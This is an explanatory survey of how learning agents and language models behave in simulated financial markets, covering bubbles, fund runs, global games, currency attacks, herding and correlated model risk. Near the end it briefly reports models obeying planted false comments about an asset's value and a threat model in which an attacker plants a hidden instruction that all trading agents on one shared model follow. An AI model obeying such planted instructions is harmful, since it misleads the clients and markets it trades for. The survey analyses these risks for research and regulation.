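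People may have produced larger bubbles than models in Henning's study because the human traders varied more. The price range cannot explain the difference, because both groups faced it. Twenty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tend to value the share alike, and each has little reason to expect another to pay 20 for it. The participants in Henning's human markets were students, staff and online volunteers, who had 20 seconds to place their orders. When Henning and colleagues put six different models into one market, prices stayed close to value in two of the three sessions, but a noticeable bubble formed in the third.

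#### When a sensible model follows the trend

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) examined such mixtures in a different laboratory market, where six participants only forecast the price. The experimenters take the average forecast for the next period, add a dividend of 3 and divide by 1.05 to get the current price. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's value. If everyone forecasts 400, the price is 384. Participants earn up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy, and nothing if their forecast is off by more than 7.

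Five of six human groups had produced large bubbles in this market. Of 15 language models, each playing with copies of itself, four produced bubbles in every session and a fifth did in 40% of sessions. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept prices at or very near 60. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning switched on and none with it off, so reasoning does not always make bubbles less likely. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not enough to rely on the asset's value.

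The market's rules help explain why bubbles were so much larger in this experiment than in Henning's. In Henning's, an agent that knows the share is worth 14 can profit by selling at 20, but here knowing the value doesn't help a participant if the others ignore it. When five participants forecast 400 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price falls from 384 to 330, and the sixth earns nothing despite making a sensible forecast.

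About half of 50 sessions with six different models had bubbles, although only two of the six models produced them on their own. Saxena and colleagues then put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. It began by forecasting 60, and when this failed, it switched to predicting the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points a period, while the Qwen agents earned 388, and it made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but it blended the trend with more cautious forecasts, which dampened the bubbles, and it earned only 320 points.

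A model that prices an asset correctly among its own copies may still help inflate a bubble among trend followers, for much the same reason that De Long's speculators do. Tests on a single model would miss this. But the forecasters in this market never own anything, so the experiment cannot show whether Gemini would have sold in time.

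## Fund runs and currency attacks

A run can ruin a bank or a fund even if its assets are sound. Withdrawals are strategic complements, meaning that each investor has more reason to withdraw when others do. Whether a run happens therefore depends largely on what investors expect one another to do.

### Two outcomes from the same facts

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but puts most of their money into long-term loans. Suppose 100 people deposit $100 each, and the bank can recover only 80 cents on the dollar if it calls in its loans early. If everyone withdraws, the first 80 people in the queue get their $100 and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to wait should wait too and earn interest, while one who expects them to withdraw should hurry to the bank. Either expectation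 is self-fulfilling if all the depositors share it. Deposit insurance removes the reason to hurry, and if it prevents the run, the insurer never has to pay.

A mutual fund can be vulnerable to runs even though it promises no fixed amount. Investors who sell their shares back to the fund receive the shares' current value. But in 2010 Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang pointed out that the fund may have to sell assets at a discount to pay them, and that the investors who stay bear much of the cost. They found that after poor performance, funds with hard-to-sell assets lost more money to withdrawals than other funds. The pattern disappeared in funds owned mostly by large investors, who have less reason to fear what others will do.

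Suppose a fund has just two investors. The table gives one investor's payoff.

| | Other stays | Other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Leave | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Each investor does better by 0.10 by staying if the other stays, and better by 0.20 by leaving if the other leaves. Both staying and both leaving are therefore Nash equilibria, although both investors prefer the one in which they stay.

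If the other investor stays with probability q, staying pays 1.1q + 0.7(1 − q) on average, and leaving pays 1.0q + 0.9(1 − q). Staying pays more only if q is more than 2/3, and the payoffs do not determine q.

### How private information selects an outcome

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that this ambiguity can disappear when the players have slightly different information. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to currency attacks in 1998. Economists call such models global games.

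Suppose the fund's prospects add an amount t to the payoff from staying. The table above shows the case where t is zero. If t is below −0.10, leaving is best even when the other investor stays, and if t is above 0.20, staying is best even when the other leaves. Between these values, there are two equilibria as long as t is common knowledge.

Now suppose all values of t are equally likely beforehand, and each investor sees t with a small private error. Each investor then thinks the other is as likely to have seen a higher number than their own as a lower one.

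Take an investor who sees exactly −0.10. The other leaves on seeing anything lower, and so leaves with a probability of at least one-half. Against those odds, staying is worse than leaving by at least 0.15, and this investor leaves too. So does anyone who sees a slightly higher number, which in turn gives investors with numbers a little above that a reason to leave. The argument continues upwards until an even chance that the other stays makes the two choices equal:

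t − 0.2 + 0.3 × ½ = 0, so t = 0.05

The same reasoning works downwards from 0.20 and also stops at 0.05, so investors stay if they see more than 0.05 and leave if they see less. When t is zero, both leave, and each gets 0.90 instead of 1.10. Leaving is risk-dominant there, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to stay or leave.

Even tiny errors matter because neither investor can be sure what the other saw, or what the other thinks they saw. If a public signal is precise enough relative to the private ones, it restores the shared knowledge, and the two equilibria can return.

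### Learning and reasoning investors in a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from 2026, put learning agents and language models into a version of Chen, Goldstein and Jiang's fund. Thirty investors decide at the same moment whether to redeem, and another 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. If W of the others redeem, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

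Here θ (theta) measures the strength of the fund's investments from 0 to 1, and the 1.25 means the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to raise a dollar. When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do.

Whatever the others do, an investor does best to redeem if θ is below 0.5 and to stay if it is above about 0.76. Between those values, there are two equilibria if everyone knows θ. If investors instead observe θ with private errors, they redeem when their estimates fall below the global-game threshold, which is about 0.57.

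The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds in each of 25 runs, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each of the 30 language-model investors was a separate call to DeepSeek's R1, and all received the same instructions, which included the payoff formula.

When everyone knew θ, both kinds of investor redeemed below 0.5 and stayed above 0.76. Between those values, the Q-learners all redeemed up to a θ of 0.558 and all stayed above it, consistently across runs. That threshold is the best reply when each of the 29 other investors decides by tossing a coin. The Q-learners probably settled there because they begin by choosing at random, so each first learns to respond to others who are doing the same. The global-game threshold is slightly higher because it is the best reply when every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. The average number of redemptions is the same as with coin tosses, but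 very large withdrawals are more likely, and these do disproportionate damage.

In the middle range, some language models redeemed and others stayed. To find out why, Anand and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning that each investor wrote before deciding. At a θ of 0.55, staying is worthwhile only if at most 13 others redeem. Investors that assumed everyone would settle on the better outcome stayed. Those that gave the others even odds of redeeming expected 14 or 15 redemptions and redeemed, as did those that planned for the worst case. The investors calculated the break-even number almost perfectly and differed only in what they assumed about the others. Since the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to change the assumption.

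Anand and colleagues argue that this disagreement shows strategic reasoning, because a model that only retrieved a known solution would always give the same answer. The argument is weak because textbooks describe several ways to analyse such a game, and a model that had learned all of them could switch between them for equally small reasons.

Fewer models chose the equivalent of redeeming when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors and called the choices A and B. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the models more cautious.

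### Why Q-learners leave a sound fund

In the next experiment, the fund could default. Staying paid the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, and the average payoff was the same as before. An investor who cares only about the average should behave as before, and the language models did. The Q-learners redeemed far more often, and all of them stayed only when θ was above roughly 0.85.

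At a θ of 0.8, staying is the right choice even if all 29 others leave, because it still pays 1.05 on average. If everyone stays, the correct value of staying is 1.60. An agent that has learned this value moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards zero after each default, so five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94. The agent then prefers the certain payoff of 1 from leaving and stops collecting evidence about staying. The chance of five consecutive defaults is about one in 3,000, but the agents train for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

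This is the same bias that unlucky results gave the speculators in the study by Dou and colleagues, and Anand and colleagues call it by an older name, the hot stove effect. Two features of a fund make it worse. First, redeeming always pays exactly 1, so a Q-learner never has bad luck with it that could lead it back to staying. Only a random experiment can do that, and by the end of training an agent stays by random choice only about once in 300 decisions. Second, the experiment is less rewarding when others have left. If everyone else is still invested, one success raises the agent's entry for staying from 0.94 to 1.05 and it goes back to staying, but if all 29 others have left, the same success raises the entry only to 0.98, still below the 1 from redeeming.

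The speculators' shared mistake raised their profits, but here caution imposes costs on everyone who stays. Anand and colleagues call the result a "lose-lose" equilibrium in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account of the work.

Several variations support this explanation:

- **Smaller losses.** The researchers raised the payoff after a default from 0 to 0.75 and lowered the payoff after a success to keep the average constant. The point at which agents switched to staying fell by about 0.2, to below 0.76.
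- **Slower learning.** At a θ of 0.8, agents with every learning rate first learned to stay. Those with high rates later drifted into full redemption, while the slowest learners had not done so by the end of training.
- **Risky redemption.** In another version, the fund could run out of money, so that late redeemers got nothing. The switching point rose to about 0.95, because a mass withdrawal still hurt those who stayed more than those who left.

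The second result means that a developer who stopped the simulation early would see agents behaving correctly. Anand and colleagues expect full redemption to be the only stable outcome in the long run unless default is impossible.

With private signals that could be off by up to 0.05 and no default risk, the Q-learners redeemed more than theory predicts, though they no longer all did the same thing. The language models, by contrast, became more consistent. In one round at a θ of 0.55, all 30 reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold, and 16 redeemed. The theoretical average is about 22, but the number in a single round depends heavily on which signals the investors draw.

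Some of these models explicitly identified the problem as a global game. The prompt described how the signals were drawn, as a textbook exercise would, and the researchers tried plainer wordings only in the version without signals. The experiment therefore shows that the models can apply the theory when they recognise the problem, but real investors receive news without a description of the errors in other investors' information.

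### Two speculators attack a currency

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper is about governments that fix their exchange rate. Speculators sell the currency and profit if the government abandons the fixed rate. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, had two Q-learning programs play such a game. An attack costs 18 and brings in θ if it succeeds, where θ now measures how weak the currency is. A speculator who doesn't attack gets a payoff of zero. An attack succeeds only if both speculators join in when θ is between 0 and 100, but one is enough when θ is 100 or more.

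Yang first kept θ fixed in each session so that the programs could learn what a successful attack was worth. In 1,000 sessions for each value of θ, the programs almost always attacked when θ was well above 36 and rarely attacked when it was below 36. At 36, an attack breaks even against a partner who attacks half the time, so these programs also chose the risk-dominant outcome.

Yang calls this a bias, arguing that theory makes the two equilibria equally likely. But knowing that a game has two equilibria doesn't tell us how often each will occur. Yang also cites an experiment by Jeongbin Kim and Thomas Palfrey in which people coordinated on the risky choice only about 12% of the time. That single percentage is hard to compare with the results for programs whose behaviour changed completely at 36.

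In the main experiments, a new θ was drawn each round from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50, and each speculator received a private signal of it. The table shows the signal above which speculators attacked, so a lower number means more attacks. The figures for people come from a 2020 experiment by Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino.

| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Theory | Q-learners | People |
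|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |

The theoretical threshold falls as signals get noisier, for two reasons. A speculator with a noisy signal relies more on the average θ of 50, which is high enough to justify an attack. The partner is also more likely to attack when θ is high, so attacks tend to succeed when they are worth most. Yang emphasises the first reason, but the second has the larger effect according to the model's formulas.

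People attacked less when their signals were poor, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Szkup and Trevino attribute this to pessimism about what the other player would do. The Q-learners attacked more when signals were poor, as the theory predicts, but still too rarely, and each could have earned more by lowering its threshold for attacking.

Yang concludes that when uncertainty is high, learning programs are more likely than people to cause a crisis. This conclusion depends on the learning rate, which was 0.01 in the table. With the noisiest signals, the programs' threshold was 37 at a learning rate of 0.05, about the same as people's. At 0.1, it was 63, so the programs attacked much less than people did.

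In both the fund and currency games, fast learners overreact to bad luck and retreat to the choice with a certain payoff. Fund investors do this by leaving, which causes the run, while currency speculators do it by not attacking, which protects the currency. To judge whether this bias is dangerous, a regulator first needs to know which action gives the agent a certain payoff.

Yang also claims that crises caused by programs are easier to predict than those caused by people. The learned thresholds varied less between sessions than people's thresholds when there were 90 possible signal levels, but more when there were only ten levels and the signals were accurate.

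A public signal affected people and programs differently. In a 2004 experiment by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, people attacked somewhat more readily with public information than with private information, and their thresholds varied less. Yang's programs had a higher threshold with the noisiest public signal than with an equally noisy private one (32.4 against 26.8), and the threshold varied more. People who hear a public announcement know that others have heard it, but each program received only a number, with nothing to indicate that its rival had received the same one.

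In a final test, Yang replaced the signals with random numbers unrelated to θ. When both programs saw the same number, they attacked whatever it was. This suggests that market sentiment does not sway them, although Yang takes the result as evidence that it does. Attacking is sensible without information about θ, because it yields about 36 on average if the partner always attacks too. The results when each program saw its own random number are better evidence for Yang's claim, because some programs attacked after low numbers and held back after high ones.

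### A model of faster crises

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a global game to study what happens when AI systems replace some of the people in a market. It models these systems as rational agents that maximise their payoffs, and it contains no experiments.

Each investor decides whether to run or stay, and a crisis occurs if the fraction who run exceeds θ, now the financial system's resilience. Running pays nothing. Staying always costs c, and it earns b if there is no crisis. As in the fund, the investor at the threshold considers every fraction of investors running, from 0 to 1, equally likely, and so puts the probability of no crisis at θ. Staying breaks even when bθ = c, so the threshold is c/b. If c is 30 and b is 100, a run brings down any system that cannot survive losing 30% of its investors.

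AI changes this market in three ways. First, it improves private information. This leaves the threshold unchanged but makes behaviour near it more uniform, so the market switches abruptly from nobody running to everybody running.

The second is common information. If AI systems draw on similar data and methods, they put more weight on what they all see, which can bring back multiple equilibria and sudden joint runs. Experiments by Anand and colleagues support this only partly. Q-learners given the same information acted together, but identical language models given the same information made different predictions about what the others would do.

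The third is speed. AI systems always get out when they try, while people succeed only with probability p. If AI systems make up a fraction μ of investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.3 and p at one-half, the threshold is 0.15 when all the investors are people, 0.225 when half are AIs, and 0.3 when all are AIs. The bracketed term is the fraction of investors who would get out if everyone tried. When people try to leave and fail, their money stays in the system and helps it survive, so replacing them with faster AIs removes that protection.

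Danielsson and Uthemann describe this as a race to leave first, but their formula does not include a race, because an investor who gets out receives the same payoff whatever the order. The model also does not include time, so their warning that crises could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks rests on separate arguments about how quickly programs trade.

Danielsson and Uthemann's model gives AI systems better signals about the state of the market, but they also argue that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, since each crisis differs from those in the training data. If they are right, the uniform, well-informed runs of the first mechanism may be less likely than mistaken ones.

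One of their proposals is a central bank facility that automatically lends or buys assets once prices fall far enough. The two-investor fund shows how this could prevent a run. An investor who stays while the other leaves would normally get 0.70. If the central bank guarantees 0.85 instead, staying is the better choice when the other investor stays with a probability of more than one-third, down from two-thirds. Two investors who each think the other is equally likely to stay or leave will now both stay, so the central bank never has to pay the guarantee.

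The guarantee works only if investors take it into account before deciding. A language model could do this if its prompt included the announcement. A Q-learner would respond only after staying through a run and collecting the 0.85, or after training in a simulator that included the guarantee.

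## Many traders making the same trade

Fund investors may sell together because each fears that the others will leave first. Traders can also crowd into one trade without that fear if they copy one another, learn the same rule from the same history, or rely on the same model or data. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) distinguishes intentional herding, in which traders infer something from what others do, from unintentional herding, in which shared constraints or public signals lead them to similar decisions. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiding traders' orders from one another would stop copying but wouldn't stop two programs from reacting to the same news in the same way.

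### Copying earlier traders

In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another. Suppose a share is worth $110 or $90 with equal probability and always costs $100. Traders decide one at a time whether to buy or sell. Each sees what the earlier traders did and has a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time.

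The first trader follows their own signal. If the first buys and the second has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, and we assume the second trader follows their own signal and sells. Two purchases in a row therefore reveal two good signals. If the third trader has a bad signal, it cancels only one of them, which leaves a 70% chance that the share is worth $110, so the third trader buys anyway. The fourth learns nothing from that purchase, because the third would have bought with either signal, so the fourth buys too, as does everyone after. Economists call this an information cascade. In this example the crowd settles on the wrong side about 16% of the time, however many traders there are, whereas a hundred traders who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong.

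The cascade depends on the fixed price. If the price instead always equals the share's expected value given the trades so far, then after two purchases the probability of the higher value is 84% and the price is $106.90. A third trader with a bad signal still thinks the share is worth $104, but now sells because the price is higher than that. With a good signal, the trader would value the share at $108.50 and buy. Everyone therefore acts on their own signal, and their trades keep adding information to the price. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that price adjustment prevents herding in this way when traders are uncertain only about how some piece of news affects the asset's value.

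Herding can return if the market maker is also unsure whether there is any news. A market maker who thinks news is unlikely will treat two purchases mostly as noise, and might raise the price only to $101. A trader who knows that both buyers had news still values the share at $104 after a bad signal, and buys. Avery and Zemsky found that this herding need not distort prices much, because the market maker learns to discount trades made during it. Serious mispricing also requires uncertainty about how good the traders' information is. Romano notes in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, a review of this research, that even then the mispricing is short-lived.

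The evidence on whether language models copy others is mixed. According to a survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), models in Federal Reserve experiments herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, while another study found that models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a test in which each model read how many others had chosen each answer and tended to follow the majority. This tendency weakened, and sometimes disappeared, when the models discussed the question with one another instead. The result is a good reason to doubt that the test shows how models behave in conversation, but the test may be closer to a market than the discussion is, because a trading program usually sees other traders only as prices and totals.

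### Learning the same rule

Traders who pay no attention to one another can still act alike if they learn from the same record. In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, introduced what became known as the minority game. They took the idea from the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if most others stay away. In the standard version:

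1. An odd number of players, N, choose side A or side B at the same moment, and those on the less crowded side win.
2. Everyone knows which side won each of the last m rounds. There are 2^m possible histories of this kind.
3. A strategy is a table that gives a side for every history. Each player receives a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them.
4. After each round, a player adds a point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, and it follows the one with the most points in the next round.

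A player scores both the strategy it used and the one it didn't, so it avoids the mistake of the Q-learners that left a sound fund after a few defaults and stopped collecting evidence. Its difficulty is that the other players score their strategies on the same results.

Researchers measure how evenly the players split between the two sides with the ratio σ²/N, where N is the number of players and σ² is the variance of the difference between the numbers on each side. A lower ratio means more winners. If everyone tosses a coin, the ratio is 1, and with 101 players about 46 win in a typical round.

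In a game with 101 players, about a quarter will by chance hold two strategies that both prescribe A after a given history, a quarter will hold two that both prescribe B, and half will hold one of each. If recent results have put the B strategy ahead for everyone in that last group, 76 players choose B and the 25 who choose A win. If every round went like this, σ²/N would be about 26. After this round, the B strategies lose a point, and many players switch back to A the next time that history occurs.

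With a short memory, the same few histories recur constantly and large groups of players switch sides together. With a very long memory, each history is so rare that a strategy's score mostly reflects how it did after other histories, and the players do about as well as if they tossed coins. They do better than that with a memory of intermediate length. For players with two strategies each, σ²/N is lowest when there is about one possible history for every three players. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* describes the region below this ratio as maladaptive, because the players keep reacting to the record even though it contains nothing that would help a strategy predict the next winner.

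For 101 players, a memory of five rounds gives 32 possible histories, which is close to the best ratio of histories to players. A thousand players would need a memory of eight or nine rounds, because each doubling of the number of players requires one more round. So a memory long enough for a hundred learning agents may be too short for a thousand, even if each agent learns just as well.

How far this applies to markets depends on whether it pays to be in the minority. It does if traders buy at a price that the crowd has pushed up and later receive only what the asset is worth. The speculators in De Long's model instead profit from being on the same side as the crowd, because the crowd buys after them at a still higher price.

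Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, put language models into the game to study what happens as more players adopt a better model. Suppose most of 101 players use a weak model that chooses A 60% of the time, while the rest use a better one that detects this and chooses B 80% of the time. With ten players on the better model, about 44 players choose B, and it usually wins. With 40 on the better model, about 56 choose B, and it usually loses. The advantage disappears when a quarter of the players have the better model. Beyond that point, some of them should choose A, but identical copies of the model have no obvious way to decide which ones.

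In a pilot with 11 agents, a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the smaller model. Giving each agent a private random number didn't restore the advantage, because few of the agents' choices followed it. The same reversal occurred in a control where the copies shared a rule that ignored the crowd. The pilot is fairly good evidence that copies lose by making the same choices, but weaker evidence that Pro had understood its opponents.

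### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Crowding does the most damage when nobody knows how many traders are making the same trade. In Kyle's model, two competing traders who know an asset's value raise the price by an average of 67 cents for every dollar of good news. If ten traders know the value, but they and the market maker all believe there are only two, their orders raise the price by an average of $3.33 per dollar of news. If everyone had known there were ten, each trader would have ordered less, and the price would have risen by an average of 91 cents.

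Something like this may have happened to American hedge funds in August 2007. The funds were market-neutral: they bought shares their formulas favoured and sold short a similar value of others, so that movements in the whole market would hardly affect them. In the week of 6 August, several of them suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that a large fund or bank trading desk had been forced to sell a portfolio similar to theirs quickly, possibly to meet a lender's demand for cash.

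Closing such a portfolio means selling the favoured shares and buying back the others. If this moves the prices of each group by 2% in the wrong direction, a rival holding $4 of each group for every dollar of its own money loses 16 cents of that dollar, even if the market index doesn't move. The rival may then have to cut its positions too, which moves the same prices further. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. It lost about 7% in the three days to 9 August and regained about 6% on the 10th. The quick recovery suggests that forced trading, rather than news about the companies, had moved the prices.

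A second study, Khandani and Lo (2011), simulated portfolios based on five common ways of ranking shares, and a market-making strategy that traded many times a day. The market-making strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. From these results, Khandani and Lo identified two bursts of selling, one between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the market open until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also concluded that market makers began to withdraw their money on 8 August.

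Khandani and Lo did not have records of what each fund held or sold, so they inferred the common portfolio from the strategies that would have lost money that week. Who sold first is still a matter of conjecture. The simulated market maker's losses are consistent with real market makers withdrawing, but also with a wave of selling too large for those who stayed to absorb. Unlike most rival explanations, the account does explain why funds that were hedged against the market lost money together. The funds had little need to copy one another that week because their formulas had already led them to similar holdings.

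### One model behind many traders

The formulas used in 2007 at least came from separate research teams, whereas traders who rely on language models may share much more. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed each model's response to the gap and compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models acted more alike, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had built both.

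If the remaining parts of N traders' decisions each have variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/N

The second term vanishes as N grows, leaving the first, which Ross and colleagues estimated at about half the variance of a single model. Averaging across a hundred independent traders would remove 99% of their individual variance, but averaging across a hundred of these correlated traders would remove only about half.

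The estimate may overstate shared error. The researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so two models count as correlated even when they react sensibly to the same trend or analyst's view. They also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of the randomness that would make separate agents differ. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide far fewer than 21 independent observations.

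Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, used this estimate in a model of automated wealth management, where AI agents advise millions of clients and trade for them. Each client's view of the market combines something common to all models, something specific to one provider's model, and something personal. The average correlation between two clients' views is

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c)H]

Here h is the personal share, c is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the chance that two clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4, takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, and calculates H = 0.66 from chatbots' shares of usage in September 2026. The correlation between two clients' views is then 0.49, so the clients' average view varies as much as the average view of about two independent investors. Ten equally popular providers would raise this number to 3.1,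 and an unlimited number of providers would raise it only to 3.5, because different providers' models would still be correlated.

In Kohli's simulations of such a market, the tail loss, an unusually large fall in the index that the agents themselves cause, grew from 0.62% to 2.16% as the agents' share of the market rose from 1% to 15%. It didn't grow when the agents' clients concentrated on fewer models, although one would expect the main danger to be that everyone holds the same view. The simulations are based on the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022, and the agents usually manage 5% of the market. Half the clients have a rule that reduces risk when volatility rises, and 30% have one that halves their risky holdings after a 15% loss.

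The models' predictions mostly led traders to move money from one stock to another, while the risk rules made them sell everything at once. The remedies that worked therefore changed the risk rules.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each client's view | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% (±6) |
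| A cap on agents' daily trading in heavy selling | −35% (±4) |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three combined | −63% (±4) |

The combination left clients no measurably worse off. But the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and in the baseline they all apply the same risk model to the same volatility. If real platforms already use different settings, varying them would help less. The result on providers also depends on the models' views being mostly about which stock to prefer. If the models all advised clients to leave the stock market, they would cause the same kind of selling as the risk rules.

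### How much the price moves

Price impact matters as much as correlation. Kohli assumes a square-root law, under which four times the selling moves the price only twice as far, so each additional sale has less effect. Under linear impact, the price moves in proportion to the amount sold. When Kohli assumed linear impact and gave every client the risk rules, the tail loss rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share went from 5% to 20%.

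The square-root law also explains why, surprisingly, the tail loss among clients with strong views was smaller when everyone used the same model. Suppose one unit of selling lowers a stock's price by $1 when there are no other orders. If agents are already selling nine units, the price is down $3, and a tenth unit lowers it by only another 16 cents. If they are already buying nine, one unit of selling lowers it by 17 cents. A general sale therefore lowers a stock's price less when many agents are already making the same trade in that stock. This wouldn't happen under linear impact, and when Kohli tested that case, the benefit of sharing a model was no longer distinguishable from zero.

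Researchers have measured the square-root law mainly on single large orders that an investor splits into pieces. The law is less certain to hold when a large part of the market sells at once and the usual buyers step back. Kohli tried a version in which price impact rises with turbulence. When impact could rise to three times its normal level, one of three simulated markets collapsed, though none did with the combined remedies in place.

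An April 2026 version of a paper by Meng and Chen made a stronger claim, that adopting AI reduces market depth and so makes the market disproportionately fragile. In that model, shocks grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where

r = φρβ/λ

φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ measures how far their errors are shared, β is how strongly prices feed back into companies' actual value, and λ is price impact. With Meng and Chen's estimates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.28 for the first three, the factor is 1.31 if λ is 0.5 and 1.64 if λ is 0.3. The model therefore becomes more fragile as λ falls. But in Kyle's market a lower λ means that each order moves the price less, which makes the market deeper. The formula would make sense if λ measured depth, the inverse of price impact, but then Kyle's model would predict that more traders with the same information raise it. The claimed loss of depth rests on this confusion.

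The November version, *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, moves the theory to an appendix and examines regulatory filings instead. Meng and Chen compared 601 funds whose advisers disclose using AI with 1,422 whose advisers apparently don't. The AI funds' returns moved together slightly less, and their sales overlapped slightly more in three periods of market stress, but both differences could be due to chance. The labels are also uncertain, because a second language model that applied the same rule to the advisers' brochures agreed only weakly with them.

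The filings also show how easy it is to mistake other changes for herding. The similarity of managers' active positions rose by 228% between 2013 and 2025 when measured against the whole market's portfolio, but by 28% when measured against the average manager's. Among the more active half of managers, the increase became a 5% fall once Meng and Chen left out the ten largest stocks.

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that AI-driven hedge funds move together less than other hedge funds. This counts against the idea that AI of any kind makes investors act alike. It is much weaker evidence about clients who share a few chatbots, because a hedge fund may train its own model on data that nobody else has.

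### When variety helps

Traders who act alike do no harm when their shared judgment is right. Holden and Subrahmanyam showed that several traders who know an asset's value move the price to that value faster than one does. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices followed an asset's value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. The design partly explains this result, because the models received an estimate of the value and the noise traders ignored it.

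The researchers then gave every model eight comments a round, all asserting that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was now five to seven times what it was with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so this tests obedience to a false instruction more than judgment. Still, false information that reaches everyone could have a similar effect.

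Adding providers would not help when every model reads the same false news. In Kohli's simulations, such news lowered the index by about 1.2% whether clients used a few providers or ten of equal size. Spreading clients across providers did help when the fault was in one provider's model. The index fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%.

For a related reason, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, recommend that trading agents use different models. They consider an attacker who plants a hidden instruction that every agent on a shared model will follow. Adding more agents on that model does not spread the risk, and it makes the attack more rewarding. This is compatible with Kohli's findings. Kohli's ten providers do not prevent ordinary market-wide selling, but they do limit the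 damage from one compromised model. Variety can also reduce crowding in single stocks. More personalized advice cut the unusual price moves between stocks by 15% among clients with strong views, but it did not reduce market-wide selling.

Whether firms will choose different models without being told to depends on how often the majority loses. In the minority game of Chong and colleagues, a player gains from switching to the weaker model once too many others use the better one. But in a market where the best model is right on most days, a firm that chooses another earns less on most days, while the benefit comes in a rare bad week and goes mostly to other investors.

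## Testing and supervising trading agents that learn

### What firms use now

Most trading programs follow rules that people wrote. The program that sold 9% of trading volume during the 2010 flash crash reacted to the market but could not revise its rule. Many firms use machine learning only to find signals, then trade on them with a conventional program. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, described this as current practice in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). Hall also cited a Dutch survey in which trading firms mostly used simple statistical methods instead of neural networks, though most thought reinforcement learning might be promising.

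When exchanges and firms use reinforcement learning, they often give it a narrow task. In September 2023 the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning to set a waiting time. These orders wait a few milliseconds before they can trade at the midpoint between the bid and the ask, which protects patient investors from faster traders. The wait used to be the same for every stock, but a learning program now adjusts it for each stock as conditions change. The program does not choose what to buy or how much, so it has little opportunity to collude.

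Agents built on language models are common in finance but rare in trading. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of firms in a survey published that October used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all of the firms' activities, so they are weak evidence about trading.

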